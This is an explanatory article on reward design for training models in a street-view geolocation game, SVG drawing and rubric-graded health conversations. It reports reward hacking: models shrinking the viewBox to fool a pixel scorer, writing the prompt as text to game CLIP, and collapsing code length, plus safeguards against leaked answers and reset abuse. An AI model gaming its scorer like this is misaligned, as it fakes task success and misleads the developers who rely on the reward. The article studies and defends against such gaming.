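Both rules follow *OpenStreetView-5M* (Astruc, Dufour and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 5.1 million street images. Keeping sequences apart also removes clues from the camera and the car. For example, GeoGuessr players can recognise Ghana by a piece of tape on the roof rack of Google's car. Images from the same vehicle may still appear in both sets if they were taken on different days.

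### Keeping the answer hidden

When the model places a trial pin, it learns what is at the pin but not how close the pin is to the answer. If `place_pin` returned the distance to the answer, three well-placed pins would usually be enough to calculate the location, and the model could ignore the street scene. Even "warmer" or "colder" would let it narrow down the area. Kolavi estimates that about twenty pins with such hints would locate the scene to within metres. The model has only twelve turns, but even a few of these pins would turn the geography task into a search problem.

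The map could also leak the answer. If the developers stored detailed tiles only around the task locations, the model could find those locations by looking for the sharpest parts of the map. The level of detail therefore depends only on how far the model has zoomed in.

The training software could also cause leaks. TRL, the Hugging Face library that ran the training, turns every public method of the environment's code into a tool for the model. A helper method that returned the distance to the answer would become a tool too, unless the developer made it private by starting its name with an underscore.

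The model can't call `reset` either. If it could, it might skip difficult scenes until it got one with an obvious clue, which would raise its average reward without improving its geography. OpenEnv prevents this by giving the training software an interface with `reset` and `step`, and the model a separate one with only the eleven tools. The restriction therefore doesn't depend on the model following a prompt that tells it not to restart.

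Resets also have to be identical for GRPO's comparisons to be fair, so that one attempt doesn't start facing a road sign while another faces a hedge. In this environment, `reset` returns the same bytes every time for a given task, because Kolavi stored the photographs locally, fixed the initial camera heading and extracted views with a method that always produces the same pixels.

### From distance to reward

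GeoGuessr doesn't publish its scoring rule. *PIGEON* (2023), which describes an earlier geolocation model, recovered an approximate formula by recording results from the game. The score falls exponentially with the distance $d$ in kilometres. Kolavi's first reward scales it to lie between 0 and 1 and subtracts the cost $c$ of the model's actions:

$$r_{\text{game}}=\max\left(0,\ e^{-d/1492.7}-c\right).$$

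Each look lowers the score by 0.01, each pin by 0.02 and each move by 0.05. Without any actions, a perfect guess scores 1 and a guess that is 1,492.7 km off scores about 0.37.

The reward used in training has a second term that falls more slowly, and it multiplies by a discount instead of subtracting the cost:

$$r_{\text{train}}=\min\left(1,\ 0.5e^{-d/1492.7}+0.5e^{-d/5000}\right)\times\left(1-\min(c,0.2)\right).$$

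Suppose a model looks four times, places one pin and moves once before guessing. Its actions cost $0.04+0.02+0.05=0.11$. The two formulas treat large misses very differently:

| | 3,324 km miss | 18,723 km miss |
|---|---|---|
| Game formula before costs | 0.108 | 0.000004 |
| Game reward | 0 | 0 |
| Training formula before costs | 0.311 | 0.012 |
| Training reward | 0.277 | 0.011 |

Under the game formula, both guesses earn less than the penalty for the actions, so their negative results are raised to zero. They get the same reward even if the first is on the right continent and the second is on the opposite side of the world. With a penalty of 0.11, every miss beyond about 3,300 km scores zero, and with a penalty of 0.05 the cutoff is about 4,500 km.

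Kolavi found the problem by applying the game formula to 200 recorded episodes, of which 77 scored exactly zero. A GRPO group is wasted only if all eight attempts score zero, so Kolavi's claim that more than a third of the tasks taught the model nothing overstates the loss. In the other groups, the formula still gave bad and terrible misses the same score of zero.

The slower term restores that difference. Reducing a miss from 20,000 km to 6,000 km raises the score by only 0.018 under the game formula before deductions, but by 0.150 under the training formula. Any guess also earns more than no guess, because even a point on the opposite side of the Earth earns about 0.007 after the largest discount.

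Rewarding every guess matters because models often fail to answer. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in a separate street-view environment. On rounds from the GeoGuessr world championships, 45.7% of episodes scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 often declined, but when they did guess on a second set of scenes, they averaged more than 4,300 points out of 5,000.

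### A better score in fewer turns

Before training, Kolavi ran fifteen existing models on the held-out tasks. Qwen3.5-4B came ninth. It was small enough to train on one graphics processor and could already use the tools, so Kolavi chose it and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The main run made 1,000 updates, each from eight attempts at one scene. It took about ten hours on four Nvidia A100 processors and cost about $100.

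Kolavi tested checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, with four attempts at each of the 200 held-out scenes. The scores use the training formula:

| Updates | Score | Turns | Looks | Pins | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4825 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1,226 km |
| 50 | 0.4968 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1,308 km |
| 100 | 0.5600 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 964 km |
| 150 | 0.6113 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 714 km |
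| 200 | 0.6393 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 675 km |
| 1,000 | 0.6445 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 662 km |

The trained model did better than the original on 169 of the 200 scenes. It came second among eleven models, behind Claude Sonnet 5 (0.6952) and ahead of GPT-5.4 mini (0.5732). The largest Qwen3.5 model, with about a hundred times as many parameters as the trained model, scored 0.4466. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 200 updates, and stopping at 250 would have saved about $70.

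Some of the rise in score may come from the formula's discount for actions. If the reported scores include this discount, a model that stopped losing 11% of its score to it would go from 0.4825 to 0.542 without guessing any better. That increase is more than a third of the total gain. The median error, which doesn't depend on the discount, fell by almost half.

### Guessing, cheating or recognising

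By the end of training, the model usually answered from the first view, in about 66 tokens. Its guesses were still better than random. It named the right country for 33% of scenes, up from 21%, and placed about a fifth of its guesses within 200 km of the true location. Kolavi estimates that random points on land would be about 8,000 km off on average.

Always guessing the same central European city would be a tougher baseline than guessing random points, and should do better, because Mapillary's panoramas are concentrated in Europe. But the trained model's answers depended on the scene. It gave the same coordinates in Rome in separate attempts at Italian scenes, and repeatedly chose a point near Helsinki for Nordic scenes. It seems to recognise the region and then name a city there.

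Kolavi also spent a day looking for reward hacking. The model could not learn anything about the answer from trial pins, identify the task from the observations, or find the location in the prompt or metadata. Memorisation was unlikely because the run used only 1,000 of the training scenes, each in a single group, and the held-out scenes came from different sequences at least 1 km away.

This is good evidence that the model did not exploit a leak or remember particular streets. But Kolavi wanted a model that would read road signs and gather evidence, and got one that recognises a region at a glance. The scorer measured distance correctly but, apart from a penalty for each action, did not measure how carefully the model had looked.

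### Why the model stopped looking around

Kolavi blames the distance at which the game reward reaches zero. Nearly a third of the untrained model's guesses were beyond it, so the model could improve most by avoiding huge misses. The quickest way was to trust its first impression instead of reasoning towards another continent. Kolavi therefore recommends a reward without a cutoff, so that a careful guess 4,000 km off would score higher than a careless one 12,000 km off.

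However, the training formula already has this property. Before costs, it gives 0.259 for a miss of 4,000 km and 0.046 for one of 12,000 km. Avoiding huge misses therefore earned more reward in training, but the cutoff can't explain the change in behaviour, because the training reward didn't have one.

The action penalties offer a more direct explanation for why the model stopped exploring. A perfect guess after actions with penalties totaling 0.11 scores 0.89, the same as an immediate guess about 270 km off, so exploring has to improve the guess considerably to be worthwhile. In Kolavi's other two configurations, the penalties were a fifth as large, which lowers this distance to about 50 km, and the models did not stop exploring as completely.

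A similar penalty had an even stronger effect in *VTool-R1* (2025), which trained vision-language models to use image-editing tools. Penalising failed tool calls soon drove tool use to zero.

But models can also give up tools that carry no penalty. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a model that could zoom in on parts of a picture while answering questions about the positions of objects. The training did not penalize zooming, and attempts that ran over the turn limit did not count against the model. Even so, the share of attempts that used the tool fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%.

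Kim and colleagues then varied the training. A model that never had the zoom tool reached 58.1% accuracy, slightly less than the model that had it and stopped using it, which suggests that early zooming may have helped that model learn. A bonus for correct answers that used the tool made the model zoom in every time, but accuracy reached only 59.9%. Encouraging more varied attempts worked best, at 62.9%, although by the end of training the model still used the tool in only about 3% of attempts. Rewarding a GeoGuessr model for looking around might likewise make it look around more without improving its guesses much.

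Other research suggests that the tools may contribute little. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models trained with a similar zoom tool and attributed most of the improvement to the models' own abilities. The models made fewer mistakes with the tool but did not get better at using it to answer questions they could not answer without it.

In GeoGuesser Bench, the four models that were best at finding coordinates made at most about three moves per episode. When Mao and colleagues removed the movement tools, scores on championship rounds rose for nine of the 13 models they tested. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 4,352 to 4,646 points. Most models benefited mainly because they no longer ran out of steps. This shows that walking isn't necessary, but it doesn't show that one view is enough, because the models could still turn the camera and zoom.

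Results from Kolavi also suggest that extra turns don't help. Among nine models that Hugging Face had not trained, those that took more turns tended to score lower (correlation −0.75). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.94 to −0.17. None of these models had trained on Kolavi's reward, so the pattern doesn't show how that reward changes behaviour.

The test harness may have contributed to the pattern. During training, the model kept every image from the episode in its context, but the test harness showed only the current image, so a model that turned away from a sign could no longer see it when guessing. Every model faced this restriction, but it did more harm to those that looked around. The average of 1.1 turns also comes from this harness, which the model had not trained with.

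Qwen3.5-4B also had trouble with long episodes. Before training, it invented tool results in 32 of 200 episodes, such as the outcome of a pin it had never placed. Kolavi thinks fixing this accounted for a good part of the gain. A model that answers on its first turn has little chance to invent results, so shorter episodes could have improved accuracy even if looking carefully is useful in principle.

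### Three training runs

Kolavi trained the 4B model in three configurations. Training looked unstable in the first run, as the model's outputs became less varied and the size of its gradients rose from 0.18 to a peak above 11. Twice, stopping seemed sensible. The second run was meant to be more stable, and it was, but the model improved much less than in the first.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
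| Advantage divided by the group's spread | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Scenes per update | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Action costs | Full | One-fifth | One-fifth |
| Gain in score | 0.162 | 0.033 | 0.072 |

The first row refers to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards in GRPO. A project on painting watercolours also turned this off. Suppose four of eight immediate guesses are 660 km off and the other four are 770 km off. Their rewards are about 0.759 and 0.727, so the standard deviation is 0.016. Dividing by it turns advantages of ±0.016 into ±1.

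In run 1, the standard deviation of the rewards was typically 0.016, so dividing by it multiplied the advantages by about 60. As the model became more consistent, its rewards moved closer together and the multiplier grew, so small differences in distance still produced strong updates.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that the division helps when small differences in reward are real and hurts when they are mostly noise. Distance is an exact measurement, so a guess that scores slightly higher is slightly closer, unless the difference comes from action costs.

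The division also limits the effect of lowering the action penalty. Suppose that all eight attempts name Rome, seven of them immediately and one after a single look. The attempt with the look gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether the penalty for a look is 0.01 or 0.002. The division cancels the size of the penalty, just as it cancelled the small weight on the search agents' retrieval bonus. Once the model gives the same answer every time, even a tiny penalty strongly discourages looking.

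Kolavi concludes that this amplification produced most of the learning in run 1, but the runs don't establish that. Run 3 both restored the division and removed the KL penalty, so it can't separate their effects. The two changes together recovered 0.039 of the 0.129 difference between runs 1 and 2, or about 30%. The rest must come from the number of scenes per update, the action costs, chance, or some interaction between the settings. Kolavi proposes raising only the action cost in the next run. Repeating each configuration would also help, since each ran only once with this model.

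Kolavi's explanation of why the number of scenes matters is also doubtful. Kolavi says that, with two scenes per update, the standard deviation includes the difference between an easy scene and a hard one. Run 2 had no multiplier, because division by the standard deviation was turned off, though its median recorded standard deviation of 0.19 would correspond to a multiplier of about 5. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the training software, the recorded figure covers the whole batch, while the division uses the rewards for one scene. If the software worked as documented, run 3 amplified small differences within each scene just as run 1 did.

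### Wrong numbers that looked normal

Hugging Face's article lists six measurement errors, all of which produced believable results. In one case, Kolavi wanted to test adapters trained on a 2-billion-parameter model, but the server had loaded the 4-billion-parameter model. The server attached the adapters to it without an error message, and the four resulting scores were between 0.469 and 0.479. The untrained 4B model scored between 0.465 and 0.500 in different rounds of testing, so it looked as though training had brought the 2B model up to the 4B model's level.

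In another case, a network connection failed and 13% of requests returned a "page not found" message. The test software recorded these messages as empty replies from the model, so the affected episodes used up their turns and scored zero. One checkpoint scored 0.4475 as a result, and the model seemed to have gotten worse during training.

Such a fault also affects models more often if they look around more. If each request fails at random 13% of the time, an episode with seven requests has a 62% chance of at least one failure. A faulty connection could therefore make careful exploration look like a bad strategy.

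## Drawings compared with a target picture

When a visual task has a target picture, a program can score a drawing by measuring how much it differs from the target.

Language models can draw because some picture formats are text. Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) describes a picture as a list of shapes with positions, sizes and colours. This code draws a red disc on a white square:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
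  <rect width="100" height="100" fill="white"/>
  <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="30" fill="red"/>
</svg>
```

The `viewBox` sets the canvas to 100 by 100 units. A program called a renderer turns the code into pixels. Unlike a photograph, an SVG drawing stays sharp at any size, and a designer can move the disc by changing one number. In the image-to-SVG task, a model receives a picture and has to write code that reproduces it.

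### Scoring the picture instead of the code

Developers can train a model for this task by imitation, using pictures and the code that produced them. This training compares the model's code with the original code, not the pictures they draw. A model could draw the same disc as a path of four curves, and nearly every token would count as wrong. Writing `r="80"` instead would get only one number wrong but turn the whole square red.

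Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, compared the pictures instead. In their method, reinforcement learning from rendering feedback (RLRF), the model writes 64 programs for each target. A renderer draws them all, a scorer compares each drawing with the target, and GRPO makes the better programs more likely. (This version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

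The reward is a weighted sum of several terms. The simplest one compares pixels:

$$R_{\text{pixel}}=\max\Big(-1,\ 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are matching pixel values in the target and the drawing, and $N$ is the number of values. The scorer first puts both pictures on the same scale by subtracting each picture's mean from its pixel values and dividing by its standard deviation. The average squared difference then equals $2-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two pictures, so the reward is $2\rho-1$, with a floor of −1.

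Suppose the target is a black disc that covers 10% of a white canvas, and the model draws a disc of the same size. If the discs coincide, the reward is 1. If they overlap by half, the correlation is $(0.05-0.01)/0.09\approx0.44$ and the reward is about −0.11. If they don't overlap at all, the reward is −1, whether the drawn disc is right beside the target or in the far corner. The problem is worst for thin lines, because a small shift separates them completely. The normalisation also hides some errors, so a pale grey disc in the right place gets the same reward of 1 as a black one.

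An edge-based version of the term finds the outlines in both pictures, then thickens and blurs them so lines that narrowly miss each other still overlap.

Another term uses DreamSim, a model that converts each picture into a list of numbers representing its content and compares the lists. It can recognise that two drawings both show a strawberry even if one is slightly shifted, but it is less sensitive to exact positions. (The published formula is $1-2\times\text{sim}$, which rewards resemblance only if "sim" is a distance.)

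The last term discourages long code:

$$R_{\text{len}}=1-\left(\frac{\max(0,\ L_{\text{pred}}-L_{\text{gt}}/2)}{L_{\text{gt}}}\right)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the length of the model's code and $L_{\text{gt}}$ the length of the original. If the original has 1,000 tokens, a program of 1,500 tokens earns 0, one of 1,000 earns 0.75, and anything up to 500 earns 1. On its own, this term would give full marks to an empty file.

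Rodriguez and colleagues tested several of the terms separately on a model with 3 billion parameters. DINO similarity compares pictures using another network's representation, and LPIPS estimates how different they look to people:

| Reward | Pixel error (lower is better) | DINO similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 7.48 | 92.60 | 17.44 |
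| Pixels | 4.77 | 95.85 | 10.90 |
| Pixels, edges only | 4.60 | 95.60 | 10.95 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 95.90 | 11.30 |
| All terms, including length | 4.55 | 96.00 | 10.75 |

As expected, pixel rewards did better on pixel error, and DreamSim did slightly better on DINO similarity. But the differences were small, and any one of these reward terms produced most of the improvement, probably because a drawing that matches the target in one way usually matches it in the others.

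In the main experiment, imitation on 1.7 million pictures lowered the pixel error of a 7-billion-parameter model from 23.10 to 8.60. RLRF on about 16,000 pictures then lowered it to 4.01. LPIPS, which was not part of the reward, fell from 16.58 to 9.74. The model drew each test picture five times and the researchers kept the drawing with the lowest pixel error, so a single attempt would do somewhat worse. Without the imitation stage, RLRF only lowered the pixel error to 14.23, because the model could not write SVG well enough to make useful attempts.

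LIVE, a program that gradually adjusts a set of shapes to fit each picture, matched pixels more closely, with an error of 2.22. But the code it produced was on average about 18,300 tokens longer than the original, which makes it impractical to edit. After RLRF, the model's code was 248 tokens longer.

### Tiny canvases and shrinking code

Training also exposed two flaws in the scorer. At first, the renderer took the picture's size from the model's own `viewBox`, and the scorer shrank the target to match. The model learned to write `viewBox="0 0 1 1"`. At that size both pictures lost nearly all their detail, so they looked alike and the reward was high. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the target's size. As with the software repairs, the model controlled something the scorer relied on.

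The length term caused a different failure in some runs, where the code kept getting shorter until the output was unusable. Giving very short programs a reward of −1 was one possible fix, but starting the length term's weight at 0.1 and raising it gradually was more stable.

Code that doesn't render needs a rule as well. *VFIG* (2026), which converts figures into SVG, averages four scores and gives invalid code zero.

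### Four tasks in one training run

*VectorGym* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended RLRF to four tasks: turning a sketch into SVG, editing an SVG drawing, drawing from a description, and describing a drawing in words. People made the sketches, edits and descriptions. The three drawing tasks have reference drawings, so the scorer can still compare pictures. For the fourth task, it measures how similar the model's description is to a reference text.

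Mixing tasks makes the size of the advantages harder to control. The VectorGym version of GRPO subtracts the mean of each group of eight from the rewards in that group but divides by the standard deviation of all 1,344 rewards in the batch, so a group of nearly identical drawings doesn't get the large multiplier that amplified small differences in the geography game.

Training raised the overall score of Qwen3-VL 8B from 58.74 to 66.05, just above GPT-4o's 64.93 and well below Gemini 3 Pro's 73.17. The comparison doesn't show whether training on the tasks together works better than training on each separately.

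The largest gain, 10.3 points, was in describing drawings, and part of it came from the choice of reward. On the text-similarity measure used in training, the trained model scored 79.76 and beat every other model, including Gemini 3 Pro at 72.27. But a judge model gave the trained model's descriptions only 35.8 out of 100, compared with 70.4 for Gemini's.

### The render as an observation

In RLRF's image-to-SVG task, the model never sees its own drawings. Only the scorer does. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RefineSVG*, let the model look at its first draft and correct it once. In pseudo-code:

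```
class CopyPicture:
    def reset():
        drafts = 0
        return target

    def step(code):
        drafts = drafts + 1
        picture = render(code, size_of(target))
        if drafts == 1:
            comparison = [target, picture, difference_map(target, picture)]
            return comparison, 0, False
        return "", score(picture, target, code), True
```

The difference map compares brightness, colour and edges, showing matching areas in black and the worst errors in red. If the model has drawn a disc too far to the left, the map shows colour where the drawn and target discs don't overlap, and the model can change `cx` in the second draft.

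The reward depends only on that second draft. It combines pixel error (weight 0.3), DINO similarity (0.5) and code length (0.2), or is −0.5 if the code is missing or doesn't render. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the tokens of both drafts. If the model spoils a good first draft, training therefore discourages that draft along with the bad correction.

The picture is an observation that gives the model information for its next attempt, while the reward determines how the weights change. If the scorer gave every final drawing the same number, training would not teach the model to correct its drawings, however detailed the difference map was. A model can get better at drawing with only a numerical reward. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to draw from descriptions, its drawings improved even though it could not process images.

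To test the value of the second look, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method. The full version also includes a stage of imitation on 20,000 examples of flawed drafts with their corrections. These are the DINO similarities on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a second look | 0.872 | 0.880 |
| Second look, no correction examples | 0.789 | 0.889 |
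| Correction examples, render without difference map | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Full method | 0.887 | 0.921 |

Seeing its errors helps a model only if it has learned how to use that information. Liu and colleagues conclude that visual feedback while drawing is essential for getting the best performance from larger models, but most of the 7B model's gain disappears without the correction examples, and the 3B model does much worse with a second look than without one. Training with repeated corrections, but no examples of them, collapsed early.

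### Scoring every stroke

A single reward for a finished drawing can't tell the model which shapes helped. If a program draws nine shapes well and a tenth in the wrong place, all its tokens get the same advantage. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *IR4RL*, solve this by rendering the unfinished drawing after every command. If $F_j$ is the pixel score after command $j$, that command earns

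$$\Delta_j=F_j-F_{j-1}.$$

Suppose a blank canvas scores −1. The background raises the score to 0.2, a disc raises it to 0.6, a misplaced line lowers it to 0.3, and a final shape raises it to 0.5. The four commands receive rewards of +1.2, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.2, which add up to the total improvement of 1.5. The line gets a negative reward even if the finished drawing is the best in its group.

Each token then gets credit for the changes that follow it, and the credit shrinks with distance:

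$$A_t=A^{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge t}\lambda^{\,b_j-t}\,\Delta_j.$$

Here $A^{\text{outcome}}$ is GRPO's usual advantage for the finished drawing, and $b_j$ is the position of the token that completes command $j$. The best settings for SVG were $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=0.9$. With these settings, a token five places before the end of a command gets $0.9^5\approx59\%$ of that command's credit.

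With $\lambda=1$, the sum is simply the final score minus the score before the current command, so the model can't profit from improving the drawing and then undoing the improvement. With $\lambda=0.9$ this guarantee no longer holds, because an early gain counts for more than a later loss of the same size. The results show no sign that this was a problem in practice. They come from OmniSVG-4B, a small model specialised in SVG, on a set of illustrations:

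| Training | Pixel error | DINO similarity | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.11 | 85.48 | 11,300 |
| Plus score for the finished drawing | 5.08 | 92.85 | 5,700 |
| Plus scores for each command | 2.27 | 95.89 | 3,500 |
| Plus both | 1.17 | 97.48 | 2,500 |

Human judgments agreed with these measures. When people were shown the target and two drawings, they preferred the combined method's drawing to the one from finished-drawing rewards 74% of the time. Scoring the partial drawings takes up about half the time of each training step, but the combined method also did much better after equal training time. A length penalty improved the finished-drawing version, but it did not match the combined method at any penalty setting.

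Kaduri and colleagues used their own version of finished-drawing training as the baseline because the code for earlier systems was not public. This version was trained on about 51,000 attempts in total, while the main RLRF run used about a million, so the gap might be smaller with more training.

The model in IR4RL doesn't see the partial drawings, which are used only to compute rewards. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) instead feeds partial drawings back to the model as input for its next step. IR4RL depends on being able to draw the output of unfinished code. This is possible with SVG and with TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams on which IR4RL also improved results, but an unfinished computer program usually can't run.

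### Drawing from a description

A request such as "a house with a tree" or "a pelican on a bicycle" has no single correct picture. VectorGym compares the result with a reference drawing, so a model that puts the tree on a different side of the house from the reference loses points for a valid choice.

Without a target picture, the scorer can compare the drawing with the requested description. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, converts both into lists of numbers, and the similarity of the lists can serve as a reward. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the model could raise this score by using SVG's `<text>` element to write the description inside the picture, such as the words "a house" when asked for a house. They removed such text before rendering and added a judge model to the reward.

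CLIP was also a weak guide for honest drawings because it had learned from photographs and similar images, which look very different from SVG drawings made of simple shapes. The choice of text-image encoder can also affect drawing style, an unexpected difference reported in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025).

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such failures to rewards that each measure only one aspect of quality, such as agreement with the prompt or aesthetic appeal. For example, a scorer that deducts points for layout errors may reward nearly empty diagrams. *GVR-Coder* (2026) guards against this with a second reward for using about as many shapes as a reference drawing.

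For their text-to-SVG training, Rodriguez and colleagues asked a small vision-language model whether each drawing matched its description, yes or no. The training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy score on captions of everyday photographs from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. However, a larger model from the same family as the training judge gave those scores, so both judges may make the same mistakes.

*RULER* (Ran, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns each request into a rubric of six items covering content, appearance and style, and a judge model scores the drawing on each item. Training raised the average rubric score from 0.432 to 0.693 on illustrations and from 0.395 to 0.683 on icons. Because training rewarded this same kind of score, the increase alone can't show that people would like the drawings more.

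VectorGym measures how well judge models agree with people. For drawings made from descriptions, the best of seven judges had an average correlation of 0.40 with human ratings, compared with 0.81 for sketches, where the judge could see a target. Part of the difference comes from including the original human-made drawings in the average. On drawings by models alone, Gemini 3 Pro's correlations average about 0.55 for descriptions and 0.75 for sketches. Gemini also gave higher ratings than people did. Drawings that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made from descriptions averaged 4.36 out of 5 from Gemini and 2.73 from people.

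## Health conversations graded against doctors' criteria

Medical advice has no single correct version. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations in which a judge model grades each reply against a rubric. Researchers soon began using scores from similar rubrics as training rewards. Models trained this way score higher on rubrics, but judges that don't see the rubric sometimes prefer the model as it was before this training.

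### From a conversation to a score

According to the National Law Review, 262 doctors from 26 specialties helped define and write HealthBench's criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* explains that some conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail. The 48,562 criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and instruction following. Most apply to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many.

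A criterion can have positive or negative points. One gives credit for describing the common features of a skin condition, for example, and another takes points away for listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. The judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total:

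```
class HealthConversation:
    def reset():
        return conversation

    def step(reply):
        met = judge(conversation, reply, criteria)
        earned = sum(c.points for c in criteria if met[c])
        possible = sum(c.points for c in criteria if c.points > 0)
        return "", earned / possible, True
```

A guide to running the benchmark, the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench*, gives a sample conversation. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. Suppose her rubric has these five criteria (the criteria and points are invented):

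| Criterion | Points | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to recognise and treat low blood sugar | +8 | Yes |
| Suggests ways to make injections less frightening | +5 | Yes |
| Advises her to discuss her worries with her doctor | +4 | No |
| Asks what other medicines she takes | +3 | No |
| Says she can safely put off insulin indefinitely | −6 | Yes |

The reply earns $8+5-6=7$ points out of a possible 20, so it scores 0.35. Without the dangerous advice it would score 0.65. A reply that contained only the dangerous advice would score −0.3.

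In the last row, "met" is a bad result, which could confuse a judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses grading instructions that explain this with examples. Under these instructions, a criterion with several parts counts as met only if the reply meets all of them, unless the parts are just examples introduced by words such as "including".

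For training, Mahmoud and colleagues give points for avoiding bad behaviour instead of subtracting points for it, and divide by the total points available. The reply above would then get 13 out of 26, or 0.5, and an empty reply would get 6 out of 26, or 0.23. The change makes no difference if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because for any one conversation the new score is the old one rescaled and shifted by a constant.

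### How closely the judge agrees with doctors

To test the judge, OpenAI also collected doctors' decisions on whether replies met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 doctors. At least two doctors graded each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

GPT-4.1's agreement with the doctors, measured by macro F1, was 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). The doctors chose "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

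*MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer judge, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for doctors compared with each other. By this measure, a good judge model agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. The test covers only the 34 consensus criteria, not the thousands written for single conversations. Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria but more lenient on those written for single conversations. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when both agree well with doctors.

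Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of the doctors' disagreements. Differences in how strict the doctors were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. Which criterion they were applying explained another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was unexplained. Doctors were much more likely to disagree when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no more likely when the medical evidence was uncertain. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of it.

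### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had GPT-4o write the rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions from reference answers, because doctors' time is expensive. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric's two essential criteria are applying the formula and recommending about 150 mEq. The rubric also has three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall.

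Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning such a list into a reward. In the first, the judge checks each criterion separately and the scorer takes a weighted average, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. Suppose a reply applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but recommends all 780 mEq at once, which is five times the reference dose. It meets one essential and one important criterion, so it scores 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. Under GPT-4o's instructions, a reply that misses an essential point is invalid. A gate could enforce this rule, but a weighted average can't.

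The wording of the pitfall could raise the score even further. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls so that meeting them is good, but the one in this example begins "Does not mention the risks". A judge that applied this literally would give the reply another 0.9 for leaving out the warning, raising its score to 0.49.

In the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the reply a single mark from 1 to 10. The judge can then let a dangerous dose outweigh correct arithmetic, but the reasons for the mark are harder to inspect. This method gave the best results overall.

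The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Training with the second method led to HealthBench scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on overall marks from a judge without a rubric. The advantage was small when that judge could see the reference answer. Using the same four general criteria, such as conciseness, for every question worked less well than using a rubric specific to each question.

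In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. All three rubric rows use the overall mark:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, reference answer but no rubric | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
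| Rubric generated from reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer to a judge-based reward raised the score by 7.8 points, adding a rubric raised it by 8.1, and adding a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12.0. Generated rubrics worked about as well as the doctors' own, provided the model writing them was given a good answer. The details of the rubric mattered less. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, and removing the importance labels raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter.

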